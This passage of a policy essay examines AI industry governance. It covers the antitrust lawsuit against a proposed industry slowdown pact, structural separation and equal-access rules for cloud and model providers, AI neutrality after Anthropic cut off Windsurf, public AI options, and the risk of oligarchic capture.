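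Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. They relied almost entirely on public statements by the companies' executives and did not allege that the safety concerns were fake. They objected that the companies had agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The lawsuit gives a reason besides Sitaraman's to doubt antitrust law's focus on consumers, since a measure that protects the public can count as an injury to customers.

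The Trump administration's first public response was hostile. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving a personal opinion. Ferguson thought the companies were asking for barriers to entry, which Narechania and Sitaraman had acknowledged as a side effect of their own suggestions. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes the same suspicion to the administration. But another senior American official wanted to hear more about the proposed collaborations before judging them.

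Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who has long campaigned against monopolies, objected on different grounds in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argues that companies can share safety information without colluding, and that collusion would weaken the threat of lawsuits. Fear of liability discourages companies from building dangerous products and investors from funding those products. A cartel could protect its members from that pressure and build political power. Teachout wants state attorneys general and private citizens, among others, to enforce the law, so that an industry that captures the federal government still faces enforcement from elsewhere.

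Teachout's point about sharing information is good, but it doesn't cover the harder part of Amodei's plan, an agreement to go slower. Liability also works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Teachout expects that investors won't fund a company that admits its product could destroy civilization, but two months after Amodei warned of catastrophic damage, investors bought Anthropic's shares in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever.

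Sitaraman's 2024 article and 2025 post predate this dispute, so they are not evidence that he shares Teachout's position. People who distrust monopolies can reasonably disagree about it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" but still propose a way to structure safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading company may sincerely fear an accident and also benefit if its competitors slow down.

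The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of a panel of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. One suggested that the agencies answer promptly when companies ask whether a particular plan is legal. The same expert warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

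Another cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the claim that competition itself was the danger. The argument for a slowdown is uncomfortably close to the engineers' argument, so guidance may be enough to allow sharing test results but not an agreed limit on speed.

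By November, Amodei was asking Congress to set the limits. In the second essay he proposes a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. He notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had already advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. If a law set the pace, rivals would not have to agree on it among themselves, which would remove much of the worry about a cartel. Ferguson's worry about barriers to entry would remain, because audits and evaluators would take a larger share of a new company's budget than of Anthropic's, unless Congress applied the rules only to the companies that build the most powerful models.

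## Regulation in advance and public ownership

The law that Amodei wants would limit how fast companies improve their models. In his co-written work on AI, Sitaraman instead proposes rules on what AI companies may own and how they must treat the businesses that depend on them, along with some publicly owned AI. This goes against neoliberal policy, which let owners decide how an industry was structured and left abuses to the antitrust courts. *The Great Democracy* argued that deregulating an industry is a choice, and by the same reasoning, leaving a new industry unregulated is also a choice.

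### The case against waiting

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the structure of the AI industry doesn't change quickly, even though its products do. Chip factories and data centres cost enormous sums whichever model is best, so only a few companies can own them. Both authors are replying to the many people who would delay regulation because AI changes faster than legislators can follow.

This is right about chips and cloud computing but less so about models. In late 2023, OpenAI received about half of what businesses spent on access to models. By 2025, its share was 27 percent and Anthropic's was 40 percent, as Ramzanali and Rajan report in *AI Neutrality* (2026). A law written in 2023 to restrain only OpenAI would not have covered Anthropic, the next leader.

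Waiting to regulate also creates a problem, which David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, nobody knows enough to regulate it well. By the time its harms are plain, the companies that sell it are powerful enough to block regulation. Narechania and Sitaraman use the second half of this "Collingridge dilemma" to argue for acting now. AI companies may not become powerful enough to block regulation, since the industry did badly in the 2026 midterms despite its wealth, but regulating them late is surely harder.

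The first half of the dilemma still applies, and they make some allowance for it. Nobody yet knows how much users gain when one company designs both the chips and the cloud service, so they would not separate those two layers for now. They would instead use milder measures, such as equal-access rules.

### What an antitrust suit can't reach

An antitrust suit addresses one company at a time, for what it has already done, and can take years. By the end, a rival may be bankrupt and its customers tied to the defendant. The businesses best placed to sue often rent computing or a model from the company they would sue, and don't want to upset it. Narechania and Sitaraman would keep antitrust because big cases deter other companies, but they think courts have narrowed the doctrines that matter most for AI.

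Suppose a cloud company also sells an AI application. It spends $4 on computing for each customer and sells the same computing to a rival application company for $8. Each company spends another $3 per customer to run its application, so the total is $7 for the cloud company and $11 for the rival. If the cloud company charges $10, it makes $3 on each customer, while the rival loses $1 by matching that price. Lawyers call this a price squeeze, and it drives the rival out of business even though the rival is just as good at running an application.

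The squeeze also costs the cloud company money, because it makes 4 when the rival serves a customer and only 3 when it serves that customer itself. It therefore needs a further motive, such as the hope of charging more than 10 once the rival has gone.

The rival would probably lose in court. Predatory pricing means selling below cost, and 10 is well above 7. Even if a company does sell below cost, the plaintiff must show that the company could later recover its losses. The 2009 Supreme Court decision in *linkLine* weighs against a complaint that the wholesale price of 8 is too high. AT&T sold internet lines wholesale to other internet providers and competed with them for retail customers. The providers complained that AT&T charged them a high price for the lines and its own customers a low one. As Narechania and Sitaraman recount, the Court held that AT&T had "no duty to deal in the wholesale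 market" and so did not have to treat competitors the same as its own retail business. In the example, the cloud company could likewise defend each price separately, even though the two together ruin the rival.

The rival could also argue that the cloud is an "essential facility", something a monopolist controls and could easily share but competitors can't reproduce. But the Supreme Court has never adopted that doctrine. The rival also has access, at a price, and could in principle rent from another cloud company.

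### Separation and equal access

Structural separation would bar a cloud company from owning applications. Congress did something similar in the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. A railway that owns a coal mine has a reason to overcharge competing mines for freight, and separation removes that reason. The rule is also easy to enforce, because a regulator only has to check what a company owns. Narechania and Sitaraman think separation would be most useful between cloud computing and the layers above it.

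However, separation by itself would leave the price of computing at 8. Every application would then cost 11 to provide, and customers who had been paying 10 would pay at least 11. They would be better off only if fairer competition produced better applications or the price of computing fell.

Equal-access pricing lets the company keep both businesses but makes it charge everyone, including its own application division, the same published price. The division then has costs of 11 and records a loss of 1 on each sale at 10. But the 8 it pays for computing stays within the company, which still makes 3 overall. To help the rival, a regulator must also forbid the division to sell at a recorded loss. The company could then raise its application's price to 11, or cut the price of computing to 7, which would lower the rival's costs to 10.

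A regulator could also set the price of computing. If it set the price at 5, the cloud company would make a profit of 1 and the rival could provide its application for 8. Narechania and Sitaraman include rate-setting among the possible tools. They think equal-access rules may work less well than separation against self-preferencing, because someone has to keep checking how the company treats its customers.

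### Would the rules deter investment?

A cloud company has less reason to build data centres when it earns less on each unit of computing. The Supreme Court warned in *Trinko* (2004) that forcing a company to share its facilities may discourage both the company and its rivals from investing in them.

Narechania and Sitaraman answer that the rules encourage investment further up the stack, because investors will fund more start-ups if the law stops dominant platforms from crushing them. Their main example is the internet, where regulators stopped the companies that carried the traffic from favouring their own services, and online businesses flourished.

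The comparison is useful but imperfect, because much of the early internet ran over telephone lines that already existed, while AI companies are still building their infrastructure. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle expected to spend about $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026). If regulators set a low price, they could do much more damage to construction on that scale than to a finished network. This is a reason to be careful about regulating prices. It is a weaker objection to equal access, which lets the cloud company choose its price as long as it charges everyone the same.

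The rules could also keep out new companies that can't afford to comply, but a law could avoid most of this by applying only to large providers.

### Neutrality for AI models

*AI Neutrality* and *After the AI Crash* come from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which Sitaraman directs, but he wrote neither. Asad Ramzanali, the Accelerator's director of AI and technology policy, wrote the first with Akhil Rajan, a graduate student at Yale, and the second alone. Sitaraman commented on both papers. They develop the programme of the 2024 article, but the details are their authors' own.

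Ramzanali and Rajan apply equal access to AI models, borrowing from net neutrality, Tim Wu's 2003 proposal to stop broadband companies from favouring some internet traffic. Under their proposal, a company that sells access to its model could not unreasonably discriminate between similar customers in access, price, speed or quality, and its own applications would count as customers. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* would still let providers sell different levels of service and refuse customers because of illegal activity or security risks.

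Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding agent relied by default on an Anthropic model. When news broke that OpenAI might buy the start-up, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access. Anthropic executives said they did not want to help their chief competitor. Anthropic also sells its own coding agent, Claude Code, so it had a second reason to cut off Windsurf.

Windsurf is better evidence than the hypothetical cases in the 2024 article because a model provider cut off a business that depended on it. It is also an awkward case for the rule, which would have made Anthropic supply a company that its largest rival was about to own. Anthropic might reasonably have worried about what OpenAI could learn from that access. How the rule applied would depend largely on whether regulators treated that worry as a security risk or an excuse.

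A provider can also harm a customer without cutting it off, by answering its requests a little more slowly. Ramzanali and Rajan acknowledge that this is harder to detect. A start-up would struggle to prove that the delay was deliberate, so the rule would need a regulator able to measure response times from outside.

Defenders of the market reply that no provider leads long enough to abuse its position. Ramzanali and Rajan call this pattern a "serial monopoly" and argue that even a short lead can grow into lasting control. Their own market figures are evidence against this, since they show that OpenAI lost its lead within two years. But an application company can go bankrupt in much less time, so the rule may be worth having even if no provider dominates permanently.

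*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) suggests a narrower test for when a provider should owe such duties. They would apply only if, among other things, customers faced real switching costs and the provider competed with them. A small model developer that sells no applications would therefore be exempt. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue again for a rule against unjust discrimination. Tom Wheeler is a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which wrote the net neutrality rules.

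### Public options and national champions

Government could compete with the cloud company instead of regulating it. Competition disciplines both the public option and private companies, because customers can leave either one. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a study of rubbish collection in Minneapolis, where the city's own service became more efficient after private collectors began to compete with it.

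In the price-squeeze example, a public cloud that sold computing for 7 would let the rival match the price of 10. The public cloud could do this without losing money even if its costs were 75 percent higher than the private company's 4. A public option can therefore be useful even if it is much less efficient than the company it competes with, provided that the company has been charging far above its costs.

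Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, make the fullest argument for public ownership in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). By "public AI" they mean both public options and utility-style regulation of private companies. The paper responds to the claim that America needs its largest technology companies, free of new restraints, to stay ahead of China. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, has said that breaking up American technology companies would let Chinese ones dominate.

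Sitaraman and Pascal think relying on such "national champions" is dangerous. A company with no serious competition can charge the government too much and stop innovating. Its owner may also disagree with government policy, and Sitaraman and Pascal cite Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite service during the war in Ukraine. Many large technology companies do business in China or depend on it for hardware, so their interests will sometimes conflict with those of the United States. If the government could build its own AI, it would not have to accept a contractor's terms.

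Sitaraman and Pascal's argument about dependence is strong, and it holds even if the government's AI isn't the best in the world. Their argument about innovation is weaker. Defenders of large companies often cite Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T when it was a telephone monopoly. Sitaraman and Pascal correctly reply that AT&T was heavily regulated. This shows that a monopoly can innovate under regulation, but it doesn't show that competition would have produced more innovation.

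They also argue that if a dangerously powerful AI appears, public employees should be the first to deal with it. The government could keep it in a classified facility and would have less reason than a company to release it early. This might well reduce the risk of an accident, but it would not reduce the danger of a coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. It could increase that danger, because secrecy would keep outsiders from checking what the officials in charge were doing.

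### Can government afford it?

Sitaraman and Pascal anticipate the objections that public AI would cost too much, that government can't hire or build quickly enough, and that public AI would duplicate what companies already do. They reply that it would add to private investment, and that building up the government's expertise is worthwhile on its own, since officials who understand AI are harder to overcharge. They also cite as precedents the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Operation Warp Speed, which sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines.

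These examples show that government can pay for great technical achievements, but not all of them show that it can run such projects alone. Operation Warp Speed relied on private companies to develop and make the vaccines. The public and private sums are also very different. In 2024 the president's budget request included $455 million for FASST, an Energy Department AI programme that Sitaraman and Pascal discuss. The five companies planned to spend about 1,500 times as much in 2026.

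Other governments have had mixed results with publicly supported models. Sitaraman and Parek report that Falcon, a model from a government research institute in the United Arab Emirates, was comparable in some respects to models from Google and Meta. Japan's publicly backed Fugaku-LLM had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while OpenAI's GPT-3, released four years earlier, had 175 billion. A Japanese-language model of that size can still be useful, but it will not put much pressure on OpenAI's prices.

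Government can therefore afford public AI for research, neglected languages and its own offices. Competing with the largest companies at every layer would take far more money than any programme described here. A modest public cloud is more realistic, but Narechania and Sitaraman themselves expect it to increase competition only "marginally".

Ramzanali's *After the AI Crash* argues that AI companies may be investing far more than they can earn back. Analysts at J.P. Morgan expected $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years and estimated that the industry would need $650 billion a year in revenue to justify it. In 2025 OpenAI earned $13 billion and Anthropic $4 billion. If investors lost confidence, some smaller data-centre companies would go bankrupt, and Ramzanali proposes that federal laboratories and state computing programmes then buy their data centres at low prices.

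The revenue figures quickly went out of date. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) put the two companies' combined annualized revenue at $100 billion by July. That is still well short of $650 billion, but the gap has narrowed a great deal, and the crash had not happened by early December. Bankrupt data centres would also be less of a bargain than they look, because AI chips soon fall behind newer ones and the government would have to pay for electricity and staff every year.

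The plan's political reasoning is stronger than its forecast. Ramzanali wants Congress to prepare reforms now, because legislators in a crisis set aside anything that takes time to work out. Sitaraman similarly complains that governments patched up the old system after the 2008 financial crisis. A crash would also weaken the industry just when its harms were obvious, which would ease the Collingridge dilemma.

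One of the reforms is a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the old banking law. The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* explains that it would separate the development of AI software from the ownership of data centres, while letting the companies trade with each other. This is close to the separation Narechania and Sitaraman proposed above the cloud layer.

### Four kinds of public AI

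Governments have begun to build public AI, and Sitaraman and Parek group their efforts into four approaches. One country may use several at once. Sitaraman and Parek leave regulation out of their definition of public AI, while Sitaraman and Pascal include it in theirs.

In outsourced provision, government gets AI from private companies. This is quick, but it can strengthen companies that are already dominant and leave officials knowing little about what they are buying. India's national programme, for example, offers researchers and start-ups more than 18,000 graphics processors that belong to ten companies. India gave work first to the lowest bidders, which raised fears that they would supply old chips.

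In networked collaboration, government pays universities and non-profit bodies to do the work. New York's Empire AI put its computing centre at the University at Buffalo, near plentiful hydropower and far from the wealth of New York City. Such networks train researchers and support work that is not obviously profitable. They need steady funding and a lot of coordination to compete with companies for talent.

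Under state-corporate fusion, the government acts through companies it owns or influences. In the United Arab Emirates, the chairman of the AI company G42 is also the national security adviser and the president's brother. The state can steer the industry directly, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a decision serves the public or the people who made it.

A public option is AI that government pays for and runs. Japan's ABCI supercomputer is open to companies as well as public researchers, who buy time on it in blocks costing about $1,400. Sitaraman and Parek think this approach widens access and adds competition but requires large and lasting public investment. Buying chips for a public computer may also enrich Nvidia. British planners chose Intel processors for their Dawn supercomputer partly to avoid depending on Nvidia's software.

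### If oligarchs control the state

Moving away from neoliberalism does not necessarily lead to democracy. Sitaraman and Parek expect both outsourcing and state-corporate fusion to deepen inequality, because private owners keep the returns. Their two examples of fusion, China and the United Arab Emirates, are not democracies.

Fusion also looks a good deal like nationalist oligarchy, in which a few people grow rich through political connections and use nationalism to keep power. Sitaraman and Parek do not make this comparison when they describe fusion, so it is an inference, but a company run by the ruler's relatives fits nationalist oligarchy well. A government could also use the national security case for public AI to appeal to nationalism, repeating Sitaraman and Pascal's warnings about China without adopting the democratic oversight they want.

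An elected government could drift the same way. Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI companies after a crash, but says any relief should bring public benefits in return, such as shares in the companies. Taxpayers would then get some of the profits, but the government would have a financial reason to protect those profits, including any that came from monopoly.

Sitaraman and Pascal admit that the American government has abused its powers, for example by spying on civil rights leaders. They propose strict privacy rules and independent oversight, and they expect Congress, the courts and the press to hold public AI to account. These safeguards could restrain an ordinary government, but they would do much less against one that oligarchs had captured, because the oligarchs would choose the overseers.

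Doing without public AI would not solve the problem either, because a captured government could still buy AI from private companies or force them to cooperate. This would be easier if there were only a few companies. The measures are therefore better judged by how much each adds to the government's power. Structural separation adds little, since it is a plain rule about ownership. A neutrality rule adds more, because officials decide which discrimination is "unjust" and could be harder on companies that criticize them. A single national cloud adds the most, because whoever runs it can refuse service to opponents.

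Shared ownership would make public computing facilities harder for a would-be oligarch to take over than a ministry's data centre. A coalition of European states shares the supercomputers of the EuroHPC programme, so no one government controls them all. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest a research cloud that universities, non-profit bodies and government would own together as a cooperative. However, so many owners may be slow to agree on buying the next generation of chips.
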